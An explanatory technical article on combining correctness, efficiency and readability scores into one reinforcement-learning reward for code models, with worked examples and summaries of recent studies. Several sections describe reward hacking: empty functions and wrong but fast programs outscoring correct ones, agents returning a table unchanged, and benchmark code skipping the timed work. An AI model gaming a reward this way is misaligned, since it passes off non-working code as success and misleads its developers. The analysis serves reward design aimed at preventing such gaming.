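# Combining correctness, efficiency and readability into one coding reward

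## What do the three scores measure, and why must they become one reward?

A coding reward is a number that a training procedure assigns to a program written by a language model. The higher the number, the more strongly the procedure pushes the model towards writing similar programs. Most coding rewards depend only on whether the program works, which the procedure checks by running tests. But working code can be slow or hard to read, so some researchers add scores for efficiency and readability.

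Researchers have mostly studied these qualities one at a time. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving the readability, speed or security of model-written code. Only 70 of them measured any quality besides correctness and the one they targeted. These counts are approximate because a language model screened the studies and extracted the data, though Kadam checked its decisions. A technique that makes code faster may therefore make it less readable without anyone noticing. A reward that covers several qualities at once is one way to guard against that, but it is difficult to build.

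### How a reward trains a code model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of existing text and code. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, point out that this stage improves the qualities of a whole answer only indirectly, to the extent that the examples have them. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the model based on whole answers, making those with high rewards more likely. Researchers call a model trained this way a policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each possible next token.

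One round of this training starts with a programming problem, such as returning the positions of two numbers in a list that add up to a given target. The model writes several programs for it, which differ because the model picks each token partly at random. A checker runs each program and gives it a reward. The training procedure then slightly changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, to make the better programs more likely and the worse ones less likely. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had the model write 16 programs for each problem and updated its weights 10,000 times in each main training run.

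Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a reward from a computed check, such as a set of tests, rather than from human opinion or a model of it. For code, the standard check runs the program on tests hidden from the model and rewards the program if it passes.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used method that uses those rewards to update the model's weights. It treats the programs sampled for one problem as a group and compares each program with the rest. In the simplest version, a program's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every program in the group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem in that round. This is common. Chambon and colleagues found it in around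 40 to 50% of groups at the start of one run, usually because every program in the group had failed. That run used a pass-or-fail reward that required speed as well as correctness.

Suppose the model writes five programs for the two-number problem. The scores below are invented for illustration. All except the count of tests run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Program | How it works | Strict correctness | Tests passed (of 10) | Efficiency | Readability |
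|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tries every pair of numbers in two plain nested loops | 1 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| B | Uses a lookup table to find each number's partner, in one dense line with one-letter names | 1 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| C | Uses a lookup table in clear code, but sometimes pairs a number with itself | 0 | 9 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| D | Empty function, which returns at once without an answer | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
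| E | Sorts the numbers, then searches inwards from both ends | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

### Correctness

The table has two columns for correctness because researchers measure it in two ways. Strict correctness is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. A pass rate is the share of tests the program passes. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) mentions that EffiReasonTrans, a system that translates code between programming languages, uses a pass rate.

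Program C shows the difference between rewarding strict correctness and rewarding the pass rate. With strict correctness as the whole reward, the five programs earn 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1, for an average of 0.6. Programs A, B and E each have an advantage of +0.4, while C and D each have −0.6. C needs only one small repair, but it gets the same advantage as the empty function. With the pass rate as the reward, the programs earn 1, 1, 0.9, 0 and 1, for an average of 0.78. C's advantage is then +0.12, so the update makes a wrong program more likely. C's advantage also depends on the rest of the group; if D had passed every test, the average would have been 0.98 and C's advantage −0.08.

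The pass rate helps on hard problems. When none of the sampled programs passes every test, they all score 0 under strict correctness, and the model learns nothing from the group. The pass rate still scores a nearly correct program above an empty function, though this means giving some reward to wrong code.

Both versions depend on how thorough the tests are. Kadam cites the EvalPlus project, which gave a well-known set of programming problems 80 times as many tests and found that models' measured success fell by up to 28.9%. Both versions also give A, B and E full marks, although A is far slower than B.

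That omission matters because a model that is good at writing correct code may not write fast code. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 99 problems from the practice site LeetCode in seven programming languages. Twelve models passed more than 90% of the problems. Yet correct programs from the model with the slowest code took on average 1.6 times as long to run as those from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Rua and colleagues picked problems on which running times vary widely, so the gap may well be smaller on everyday code.

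Models can also rank differently on efficiency than on correctness. In *DSEffi-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data-science tasks, GPT-5.4 passed the most tasks, 66.9%. Kimi-K2.5 passed only 40.2% but had the highest efficiency score on the tasks it passed. It kept its lead on the 131 tasks that all six compared models solved, so the lead did not come simply from passing easier tasks.

Training on correctness alone also leaves room for improvement in speed relative to human programmers. Chambon and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, only on correctness and found that 43.5% of its programs were correct. Only 18.0% were both correct and among the faster half of human solutions, and 1.9% were both correct and among the fastest tenth. Some drop would be expected even if the model's correct programs were exactly as fast as people's, since the figures would then be about 21.8% and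 4.4%. The model was therefore only a little short of the expected share in the faster half, but it produced fewer than half the expected number of programs in the fastest tenth.

### Efficiency

An efficiency score starts from a measurement, usually of running time or peak memory and occasionally of energy use. A raw time of two seconds means little because it depends on the machine and the problem, so researchers compare the program with another solution to the same problem.

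One way to score efficiency is to compare it with a single reference. *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) gave models 498 tasks in which they had to speed up an existing software library, and divided the model's speedup by a human expert's. If the expert made the software five times faster and the model made it 1.2 times faster, the score is 1.2/5, or 0.24. The best system tested, Claude 4.5 Opus, failed the tests on only 9% of tasks but scored 0.225 overall. It beat the expert on 43% of the tasks, but the overall score is a harmonic mean, which a few very low scores pull down sharply.

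Another option, used by Chambon and colleagues, is to find the program's position among many human solutions on each test and average the positions. This keeps the score between fixed limits, whereas a speedup ratio, which gives 2 to a program twice as fast as the expert's, has no upper limit. The difference matters when the score is combined with others in a single reward, because an unlimited score can outweigh a correctness score that never goes above 1.

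Many problems have no useful efficiency score. Ordinary tests use small inputs because they are meant to catch errors, and on small inputs program A's two nested loops finish about as quickly as B's lookup table. Rua and colleagues started with 1,973 LeetCode problems and found 886 on which running times were long enough and varied enough to compare. Chambon and colleagues wrote larger tests for 2,723 competition problems, but running times varied enough on only 1,302 of them. Timings also vary between runs of the same code, which adds noise to the remaining scores.

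The more serious limitation is that running time doesn't measure whether the program's output is correct.

### Readability

Readability can't be measured directly, as running time can, so researchers use several substitutes. A linter checks code against a list of style rules and counts the violations. Complexity measures count features of the program's structure. Cyclomatic complexity, the oldest in common use, counts the independent paths through the code, so each "if" and each loop raises it. A newer measure, cognitive complexity, adds a penalty for nesting them. The maintainability index combines cyclomatic complexity with the length of the program and the number of operations and variables in it.

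These measures take little compute and give the same result every time, which suits a training run that must score a very large number of programs. But they depend only on the form of the code. A variable named "total" that holds an average breaks no style rule and adds no execution path, though it will mislead readers.

Learned reward models and model judges are meant to fill that gap. A learned reward model is a network trained to predict human ratings or preferences, and a model judge is a general language model prompted to grade the code. Either can in principle consider names, comments and the overall plan of a program. But their grades can also depend on features that hardly affect how easy the code is to understand, and there is little evidence that any of these measures closely matches developers' judgments.

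### Why wrong programs score well

Programs C and D fail the task but have the highest efficiency scores in the table, and their readability scores are no worse than those of any correct program. These measurements are correct. They can occur when a training system computes the secondary scores, efficiency and readability, for every program regardless of its output. C runs slightly faster because it omits the check that would have made it correct, and its code is clean. D takes almost no time to run, has a single execution path and contains almost nothing for a linter to flag. A model judge that also received the problem statement might mark D down, but a linter has no access to the problem.

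D is a degenerate program, one that gets a good secondary score while doing nothing useful. A security score has the same weakness because, as Kadam notes, a program that does nothing is trivially secure.

Real systems produce programs similar to both of these. Ma and colleagues saw agents speed up a table operation by returning the table unchanged instead of transforming it, which is fast for the same reason that C is. Rua and colleagues found four programs that had passed the check on their output but ran in under 50 milliseconds because they skipped the work that the benchmark was supposed to time.

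Training on a secondary score alone would make such programs more common. With efficiency as the whole reward, the group's average is 0.71. D has an advantage of +0.29, C of +0.24 and B of +0.19, while the correct programs E and A have −0.21 and −0.51. The update makes two wrong programs more likely and two correct ones less likely. Kadam's review reports that reinforcement learning on a single automated quality score has led models to write trivial code.

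Benchmarks can avoid the problem with a simple rule. Rua and colleagues time only programs that pass the correctness check, and Ma and colleagues treat a change that fails the tests as producing no speedup. Training needs a more explicit rule because every program in the group must get a reward, including the wrong ones.

### Why the update needs one number

The three scores must be combined at some point before the weights change, because a training step can only make the text of program B more likely or less likely. It cannot make the text more likely for its speed and less likely for its readability at the same time, so the procedure has to settle on one direction and strength for B. In GRPO, the advantage sets both. Computing it requires rewards that can be averaged and subtracted, so each program needs a single number.

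A ranking of the group would also be enough. Given only the order of the five programs, the procedure can assign +2 to the best, +1 to the next, and so on down to −2 for the worst, and use those numbers as advantages. This discards the size of the differences between programs but still requires deciding which of any two programs is better.

That decision is hard even among the correct programs. A is the most readable, B is the fastest, and E lies between them on both scores. Tests and timings can't show which one the model should imitate, because that depends on how much readability the code's user would trade for speed. Masud and colleagues argue more generally that the goals of software compete and are hard to reduce to a single number. With C and D in the group, there is also a danger that the combined reward will rank a wrong program above a correct one, which is called an inversion.

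Designers have four broad ways of combining the scores. A weighted sum multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. A correctness gate gives no credit for efficiency or readability unless the program passes the tests. A lexicographic ordering compares programs on correctness first, then on efficiency if they tie, and then on readability if they tie again. Pareto-based selection favours a program unless another is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Masud and colleagues surveyed more than 50 papers dating up to the end of 2025, and found that fixed weighted sums were common and Pareto-based methods were absent.

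## When does a weighted sum pay more for wrong code than for right code?

A weighted sum gives each program the reward

R = w_c·c + w_e·e + w_r·r

Here c, e and r are the program's scores for correctness, efficiency and readability, each between 0 and 1, and w_c, w_e and w_r are their weights. In the examples below the weights add up to 1.

The weights determine how much of one quality makes up for a loss in another. With weights of 0.5 for correctness, 0.3 for efficiency and 0.2 for readability, a program that loses 0.3 points of readability can make up for it with 0.2 points of efficiency, because each is worth 0.06 in the sum. This is useful among correct programs, since it settles how much readability to give up for speed. But the same trade-off applies to correctness, so a program can also make up for failed tests by being fast and readable.

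### The condition for avoiding inversions

To rule out inversions, the worst possible correct program must earn more than the best possible wrong one. With strict correctness, the worst correct program has c = 1 and scores 0 on everything else, so it earns w_c. The best wrong program has c = 0 and perfect secondary scores, so it earns w_e + w_r. The condition is therefore

w_c > w_e + w_r

If the weights add up to 1, correctness needs more than half of the total.

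A pass rate makes the condition much stricter. Suppose a problem has n tests. A wrong program can pass all but one of them, which gives it a correctness score of (n − 1)/n. With perfect secondary scores it earns w_c(n − 1)/n + w_e + w_r, while the worst correct program still earns w_c. The correct program comes out ahead only if

w_c/n > w_e + w_r

The left side is the value of a single test. If all the weights add up to 1, the efficiency and readability weights must sum to less than 1/(n + 1).

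For most sets of problems, the secondary scores can safely have only a small share of the weight. *Afterburner* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2025) lists the average number of tests per problem in several sets. MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, has 3, so the secondary scores must have less than 25% of the weight. The limit is 11% for HumanEval (8.1 tests), 4.5% for APPS (21.2) and 1% for EffiBench (100). More tests make the correctness score more reliable but lower this limit. EvalPlus multiplied HumanEval's tests by 80, which lowers the limit to about 0.15%. The number of tests also differs between problems in the same training set, so the same weights may be safe on some problems and unsafe on others.

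These limits cover the worst case. If the secondary scores of the sampled programs never differ by more than 0.2, the safe weights can be much larger, because those scores can do less to raise a wrong program's reward above a correct one's. But a designer can't count on such a narrow range when an empty function may score 1 on both efficiency and readability.

### Scoring the five programs

The table gives the rewards of the five programs from the previous section under three versions of the sum. The weights are in the order correctness, efficiency, readability.

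| Program | Correct? | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 with strict correctness | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 with pass rate | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 with strict correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (nested loops) | Yes | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| B (dense lookup table) | Yes | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| C (fails one test) | No | 0.465 | 0.915 | 0.65 |
| D (empty function) | No | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| E (sorts first) | Yes | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

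With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and strict correctness, B scores highest at 0.83 and the two wrong programs score lowest. These weights are not quite safe, because the correctness weight only equals the other two combined. A correct program that scored 0 on both efficiency and readability would tie with D, which is wrong.

Replacing strict correctness with the pass rate changes only C's reward, which is now the highest at 0.915. C loses 0.05 for failing one test in ten, but it gains 0.015 over B for speed and 0.12 for readability. The group's average is 0.747, so C has an advantage of +0.168, about twice B's +0.083, while A, which is correct, is slightly below average. The update therefore reinforces C most strongly, even though C sometimes pairs a number with itself.

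With weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, wrong code can outscore right code even under strict correctness. D does nothing and earns 0.70, more than the 0.65 A earns for solving the problem. B still ranks first, but D ranks second and has a positive advantage, while A and E have negative ones.

Weights of 0.92, 0.05 and 0.03 would be safe for the pass rate on ten tests. C then gets 0.9025, less than every correct program (A gets 0.957, E 0.96 and B 0.974). But speed and readability barely affect the reward with these weights, and the gap between A and B shrinks from 0.09 to 0.017. How much such a small gap matters also depends on how GRPO rescales rewards. C still has a positive advantage of about +0.13 because the empty function lowers the average, so the update still makes C more likely.

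### Why giving up can still pay

Ruling out inversions also doesn't guarantee that attempting a problem earns a higher reward than giving up. With strict correctness, weights of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15 satisfy the condition. If an honest attempt scores 0.5 on both efficiency and readability whether or not it works, it earns 0.8 when it passes and 0.2 when it fails. An empty function always earns 0.4.

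If the model solves the problem with probability p, an honest attempt earns 0.2 + 0.6p on average. On hard problems, where p is below one third, the model earns more by writing an empty function, which gets 0.4, even though every correct program would score higher.

More generally, an attempt with secondary scores e and r pays better than an empty function only if

p > (w_e(1 − e) + w_r(1 − r))/w_c

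A larger correctness weight lowers this threshold, but the threshold stays above zero as long as wrong programs can receive the secondary scores and the honest attempt gets less than a perfect score on at least one of them.

### Does a sum help when every program fails?

Designers often add terms to the reward because a strict correctness reward gives no learning signal when every program in a group fails. A sum can still rank the failures. However, if correctness c is 0 for all of them, only the efficiency and readability terms, w_e·e + w_r·r, are left, and an empty function scores highest. This is a danger in training. When Chambon and colleagues rewarded speed alone, the model ended up writing no correct programs.

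Partial credit for correctness is supposed to avoid this. The small model that Sijwali and Saha (2026) wanted to train in *SecureCodeRL* almost never passed all the tests. About a quarter of the failures in their earlier benchmark were programs that printed nothing, often because of a missing print statement. They therefore gave a correctness score of 0.2 for valid Python, 0.4 for running without an error and 0.6 for printing anything at all. The remaining 0.4 depended on the share of tests passed. The full reward was 0.6 times this score plus 0.4 times a security score from Bandit, a tool that flags risky Python code.

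This sum can reward wrong code more than correct code. A program that prints a wrong answer but contains nothing risky earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4, or 0.76, while a program that passes every test but gets a security score of 0 earns 0.60. Even a program that runs and prints nothing earns 0.64 if Bandit finds no problems in it. A correct program needs a security score above 0.4 to earn more than the wrong-answer program with nothing risky in it.

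The experiment was too small to show whether this matters in practice. Sijwali and Saha tested each model on 20 problems. Their best version wrote valid Python on 60% of them, up from 45% before reinforcement learning, and passed at least one test on only one problem. Two other versions wrote less valid Python than the starting model. Bandit flagged nothing in any program, so the security term never separated good code from bad. They also didn't do an otherwise identical run with a pass-or-fail reward. The reported average rewards, 0.40 to 0.41, don't fit the formula. If 45% of programs are valid and none is risky, the average must be at least 0.45.

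*Option-GRPO* (2026) describes a similar reward for code that uses unfamiliar software libraries, where no ready-made tests exist. A program gets 0.7 if its output has the right type and 1.0 if it passes automatically generated tests. The reward then adds weighted bonuses for code quality and for producing the same output as other programs in the group. A passing program gets only 0.3 more than a wrong one with the right output type, so the bonuses together need to stay below 0.3. The agreement bonus is also risky because programs that all make the same mistake receive it in full.

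The best evidence on partial credit comes from a study that used no secondary scores. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models with a pass-or-fail reward and with a pass-rate reward, keeping everything else the same. In their main setup, the pass-rate reward sped up early learning, but the lead had almost vanished by the end. The final models solved 40.9% of test problems with the pass-rate reward and 40.6% with the pass-or-fail reward. Another model, Qwen3-4B, did worse with the pass-rate reward, solving 44.2% compared with 46.4%. With 16 attempts per problem, the models trained with the pass-or-fail reward solved more problems in all four comparisons, by about two percentage points.

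Li and colleagues then looked at why the extra signal didn't help. They took 392 problems on which every sampled program had failed at least one test, made one small pass-rate update for each, and found that a known correct solution hardly became more likely. On one problem, a program with an unworkable method passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time, so it earned a higher reward than a program much closer to the right method, which failed all of them because of a logical error.

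Such cases were common. Li and colleagues had another language model sort the failed programs into those that a small repair could fix and those that needed a different approach. In 116 of the 318 problems with both kinds, the program with the highest pass rate needed a different approach. The sorting depends on the model's judgment, but it fits the training results. Partial credit provides a signal when every program fails, but much of that signal favors programs with the wrong approach, and adding speed or readability to the reward does not correct this.

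### Afterburner

The Afterburner models show that a weighted sum can still produce large gains. Du and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen 2.5 3B, to improve programs over several rounds. In each round, the model receives the problem, an existing program, and measurements of that program's speed and memory use. The model writes a new version, which a separate system runs and measures. The better of the two programs becomes the input for the next round.

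They used GRPO on 984 LeetCode problems, with 16 answers per prompt and a reward that added three terms.

| Term | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 1 if the answer has the required layout, otherwise −1 | 0.2 |
| Correctness | 1 for fixing a failing program, 0.5 for keeping a working one correct, −0.5 for leaving a failing one wrong, −1 for breaking a working one | 0.5 |
| Efficiency | From −1 to about 0.76, depending on the improvement over the input program; 0 if the new program fails | 0.3 |

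The terms don't run from 0 to 1, so the inversion condition has to use the largest difference each term can make. For any given input, a passing program gets 1.5 points more for correctness than a failing one, which is worth 0.75 after weighting. A failing program can gain at most 0.4 from format. It can gain another 0.3 if the passing program is so slow that its efficiency score is −1, because the failing program's efficiency score is 0. The total is 0.70, just below 0.75, so no inversion is possible.

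The rule that sets efficiency to 0 for failing programs is essential. Without it, a fast failing program could get up to 0.53 more from efficiency than a slow passing one. Adding format would bring that advantage to 0.93, well above 0.75.

The reward also favours caution. When the input already works, returning it unchanged earns 0.45, doubling its speed earns about 0.59, and breaking it earns −0.3. An attempt to double the speed must therefore succeed about 84% of the time to earn more, on average, than returning the input unchanged.

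The trained model still improved a great deal. After ten rounds it passed 61.67% of the 300 test problems, whereas the original model had passed 27.99% in one attempt. Du and colleagues also measured the average share of human solutions that the model's code matched or beat on running time, which rose from 12.40% to 45.17%. (Their introduction gives the 45% as a combined time-and-memory score, but the results table has 38.95% for that measure.) Much of this increase comes from the model writing more correct programs. If failed programs score zero, as the low starting figure suggests, the average for correct programs alone rose from roughly 44% to 73%.

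Some of the gain also comes from the repeated feedback rather than from the training reward. After four rounds, the model passed 57.00% of problems with the measurements in its prompt and 52.51% without them. But feedback can't explain all of the gain, because a version trained to imitate pairs of slow and fast programs, with no reward, reached only 48.67% after the same ten rounds.

Chambon and colleagues point out that the share of programs slower than every human solution rose from 0.33% to 7.33%. Both figures appear in Du and colleagues' own table, the second after eight rounds. On 300 problems, that is a rise from 1 program to 22. The share that used more memory than every human solution rose from 0.33% to 10.33%. In the same table, failures fell from 72.00% to 38.33%, and the share of programs faster than every human solution rose from 0.67% to 8.00%.

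Among correct programs, the share slower than every human solution rose from about 1% to 12%, so the increase in very slow programs isn't just a result of having more correct ones. Some of these may solve problems that the original model failed, in which case even a slow solution is an improvement. It also earns a higher reward, because fixing a failing program adds 0.75 and being slow subtracts at most 0.3. Du and colleagues attribute the slow programs to the model exploring more varied solutions. They report no runs with different weights, so their results can't show whether other weights would have avoided the increase.

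### A four-part sum

*Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues, 2026) put more of the weight on correctness. The weights were 0.7 for unit tests and 0.1 each for valid syntax, a linter score and a comparison of how data moves through the program and through a reference solution. A separate penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

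If the test score is strict and every score lies between 0 and 1, these weights are safe for whole programs, since 0.7 is more than 0.3. With a pass rate, they would be safe only for problems with one or two tests, because with three tests each test is worth about 0.23, which is less than 0.3.

The method also assigns rewards to individual tokens. It gives a linter penalty to the tokens that caused it and spreads the test result evenly over the code, so the model gets more precise feedback about which part of a program to change. But if each token receives the full weighted sum, the total also depends on length. A wrong program of 200 tokens with a reward of 0.3 per token would receive 60 in total, while a correct program of 50 tokens with a reward of 1 per token would receive 50. The paper lists bias from program length among the problems that still need work.

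Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small coding model, on 5,000 examples. The share of problems the model solved on the first attempt rose from 46.0% to 65.3% on MBPP and from 41.3% to 55.6% on MBPP+, which has more tests for each problem. The gain on the harder MBPP+ tests suggests that the model learned more than how to pass a few weak tests.

In a second experiment, the model wrote programs for a simulated robot. The reward gave feedback from the simulator a weight of 0.8, and syntax and the linter 0.1 each. The model went from solving 0 of 80 tasks to solving 14. Another 27 programs ran in the simulator without completing the task.

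Neither experiment isolates the effect of the weights. Both compare the model only before and after training, and neither includes a run that rewards unit tests alone or uses different weights. The improvement on MBPP could come almost entirely from the unit tests. The paper calls for experiments that separate the contribution of its token-level rewards.

### Are the weights easy to tune?

A weighted sum looks easy to adjust. If the code is too slow, the designer can raise the efficiency weight w_e and train again. Similarly, *GDPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for several rewards, fixed the correctness weight and tried four weights for a reward based on answer length.

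Testing how a change in weights affects training takes a lot of compute. One training run of a 7-billion-parameter model took Chambon and colleagues about a day on eight servers with Nvidia H100 chips. Testing every combination of four values for each of two secondary weights would take 16 such runs, not counting repeats to check for chance differences. The best values may not carry over to another set of problems, because the number of tests and the spread of the secondary scores affect which weights are safe.

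Published results are little help in choosing the weights. Du and colleagues report one set, and Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues report one for each of their two experiments, so neither paper compares different weights on the same task. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) compared training with and without a code-quality term and found similar correctness. But Chambon and colleagues tried additive rewards alongside other designs, and the additive rewards made their models' code much less correct.

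Several recent designs keep the sum but leave out some of its terms when a program fails. Du and colleagues do this for efficiency, and the coding task in *GDPO* does it for length. *CorrGRPO* (2026) combines seven rewards and counts speed only when a program passes every test. It counts structural similarity to a reference solution even when the program fails, so a wrong program can still be rewarded for resembling a correct one.

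## What does a correctness gate prevent, and what does it still allow?

Dropping one term of a weighted sum when a program fails is a partial correctness gate. A full gate drops every secondary score. Its simplest form, the hard gate, is

R = c(1 + λs)

Here c is 1 if the program is strictly correct and 0 otherwise, and s is a secondary score between 0 and 1, which can combine efficiency and readability. λ (lambda) is the most that s can add to the reward. A wrong program gets a reward of 0 whatever its secondary score, and a correct one gets between 1 and 1 + λ.

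The collapsed reward is stricter. It pays only if the program is both correct and fast enough:

R = c·f

where f is 1 if the program's efficiency reaches a chosen threshold and 0 otherwise. A correct but slow program then earns the same as a wrong one. The two-gate reward keeps them apart:

R = c(1 + λf)

With λ = 1, wrong programs earn 0, correct but slow ones earn 1, and correct and fast ones earn 2.

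A smooth gate opens gradually. It uses the pass rate q instead of strict correctness, and multiplies the secondary credit by a function g(q) that rises with q:

R = q + λ·g(q)·s

One choice for g is q·σ(q), where σ(q) = 1/(1 + e^−q). It equals 0 for a program that passes no tests, 0.31 for one that passes half and 0.73 for one that passes all.

### Scoring the five programs

The table shows these four rewards for the five programs, with λ = 1. The secondary score is s = 0.6e + 0.4r, which keeps the 3:2 ratio of efficiency to readability from the weighted sum with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The collapsed and two-gate rewards use efficiency but not readability, and count a program as fast if its efficiency is at least 0.5.

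| Program | Correct? | s | Hard gate | Collapsed | Two-gate | Smooth gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (nested loops) | Yes | 0.48 | 1.48 | 0 | 1 | 1.35 |
| B (dense lookup table) | Yes | 0.66 | 1.66 | 1 | 2 | 1.48 |
| C (fails one test) | No | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
| D (empty function) | No | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E (sorts first) | Yes | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1 | 2 | 1.37 |

The hard gate removes every inversion, for any programs and any positive λ, because a correct program earns at least 1 and a wrong one earns 0. This guarantee requires that s can't be strongly negative. If very slow code could score −1, then with λ = 1 a correct program could earn 0, the same as an empty function.

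The hard gate also removes the incentive to give up on difficult problems, which a weighted sum can create. An empty function always gets a reward of 0, so any attempt with some chance of success has a higher expected reward.

Both results depend on strict correctness. If the pass rate replaces c in the hard-gate formula, C earns 0.9 × 1.93 = 1.74 and beats B's 1.66.

The smooth gate has the same weakness. It blocks the empty function, but C ranks first because a program that passes nine tests out of ten still gets most of the secondary credit. To rule out inversions with ten tests, λ would have to be below about 0.16. This is only slightly safer than a plain sum with a correctness weight of 1, where the secondary weights must total less than 0.10. With a steeper gate, g(q) = q²⁰, a program with a pass rate of 0.9 would get only 12% of the secondary credit and λ could be as high as 0.8, but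 this is nearly a hard gate.

### How a hard gate can still reduce correctness

The gate applies to individual finished programs, but training changes how often the model tries each method. Training can therefore favor a fast method that is harder to get right over a slow one that always works, if the fast method's average reward is higher.

In the two-number problem, suppose that program A's nested loops always work and earn 1.48. The lookup table earns 1.66, the same as program B, when it works and nothing when it contains program C's mistake. It earns more on average than the nested loops if it works more than 89% of the time (1.48/1.66). Training can therefore favour a method that fails one time in ten over one that never fails.

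The same calculation applies to a whole policy. If it writes a correct program with probability p, and its correct programs have an average secondary score of s, its average reward is

p(1 + λs)

With λ = 1, a policy that is correct 90% of the time and has an average secondary score of 0.2 earns 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. A policy that is correct 70% of the time but has an average secondary score of 0.9 earns 0.7 × 1.9 = 1.33. The reward favours the second policy even though it solves fewer problems and wrong programs earn nothing. The first policy would earn more only if λ were below 0.44.

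There is a limit to how much correctness can be worth giving up. Suppose training moves from a policy with values p₁ and s₁ to one with a lower probability p₂ and a secondary score s₂. The reward rises only if

p₂/p₁ > (1 + λs₁)/(1 + λs₂)

The right side is smallest when s₁ = 0 and s₂ = 1, which gives 1/(1 + λ). The new policy must therefore keep more than this fraction of the correct answers, so the relative loss must be less than

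1 − 1/(1 + λ) = λ/(1 + λ)

| λ | Largest relative loss of correctness that can pay | Lowest correctness, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 82% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 60% |
| 1 | 50% | 45% |

This makes λ easier to choose than the weights of a sum. A designer who will accept losing at most 5% of the correct answers can set λ to 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, regardless of the number of tests. However, the bound applies to the training set as a whole, so a policy could fail completely on a few problems if it gained enough on the others. The bound also covers only losses of correctness that would increase the reward, and a noisy or unstable training run can cause other losses.

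The two-gate reward has the same bound, since f takes the place of s. The collapsed reward has no such bound. If a policy is correct 90% of the time and a tenth of its correct programs are fast enough, its reward is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If a second policy is correct only 20% of the time but half of its correct programs are fast enough, its reward is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. A model that moves from the first policy to the second gets a higher reward even though it loses 78% of its correct answers. If almost none of the first policy's programs were fast enough, the reward could rise despite nearly any loss of correct answers.

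### Gating speed

*ACECode* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2024) is an early system of this kind. A program that passes every test gets a reward between 0.5, if it is very slow, and 1, if it is at least as fast as the best human solution the researchers had collected. A program that fails a test gets −0.3, and one that doesn't compile gets −0.5.

The penalty for failure makes this reward safer than its positive part suggests. Passing programs receive 0.5(1 + s) and programs that fail a test receive −0.3, so the difference between passing and failing is 0.8 + 0.5s. The largest relative loss of correctness that a higher s can offset is therefore 0.5/1.3, or about 38%. Without the penalty, the reward would be a hard gate with λ = 1, and the limit would be 50%.

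Yang and colleagues trained four open models with 6.7 to 7 billion parameters, and all four then wrote correct code more often and slightly faster code. The largest gain in correctness was from 49.21% to 56.35% of test tasks. The smallest, from 42.86% to 43.65%, is about one extra task. Typical running time fell by between 0.5% and 11% on tasks that a model solved both before and after training. These speed gains are small, given that the speed score made up as much as half the reward. The comparisons don't include reinforcement learning on correctness alone, so it is unclear whether the speed score helped or harmed correctness. When one model was trained for longer, its code became slower than the original model's after 18 passes through the data and less often correct after 24.

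*Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reward used by researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team. Programs that fail a test earn 0. A response without the required function gets −0.5, and one in the wrong format gets −1.5. The slowest correct program in a group earns 1 and the fastest earns up to 2.

They measured speed by counting processor instructions, which vary less between runs than running time does, and took the logarithm of the count. If the slowest correct program uses twice as many instructions as the fastest, the fastest earns 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69. Two programs whose instruction counts differ by 1% earn almost the same raw reward.

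This is a hard gate with λ = 1, and in a single group it can favour a very fast method that works just over half the time rather than a slow one that always works. Feng and colleagues saw correctness fall after roughly 5 to 10 of 30 rounds of training with GRPO, while speed kept improving. Correctness held up better with RLOO, a related method that compares each program with the average of the others and doesn't rescale the differences. They suspect that GRPO's rescaling magnifies errors in the speed measurement. If so, correctness depends on the training method as well as the gate.

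Making the speed score more sensitive also reduced correctness slightly. Feng and colleagues added test inputs designed to separate fast algorithms from slow ones. On EvalPerf, a benchmark of code efficiency, the efficiency score rose from 81.94 to 90.81, but the share of correct programs fell from 80.85% to 78.06%. On a second benchmark, Mercury, efficiency rose from 76.90 to 80.59 and correctness fell from 90.70% to 88.75%. These relative losses of 3.5% and 2.2% are far below the 50% loss that the reward could make worthwhile. Their exact size is uncertain because the results without the new inputs are identical for two different starting models, which suggests that someone copied one row by mistake.

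The paper's final recommended method trains for correctness first. It starts with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse programs. A tenth of the pairs compare speed, and the rest compare correct programs with wrong ones. It then uses RLOO with the gated reward. Averaged over the two benchmarks, correctness rose from 77.37% to 87.55% and the efficiency score from 76.18 to 83.93.

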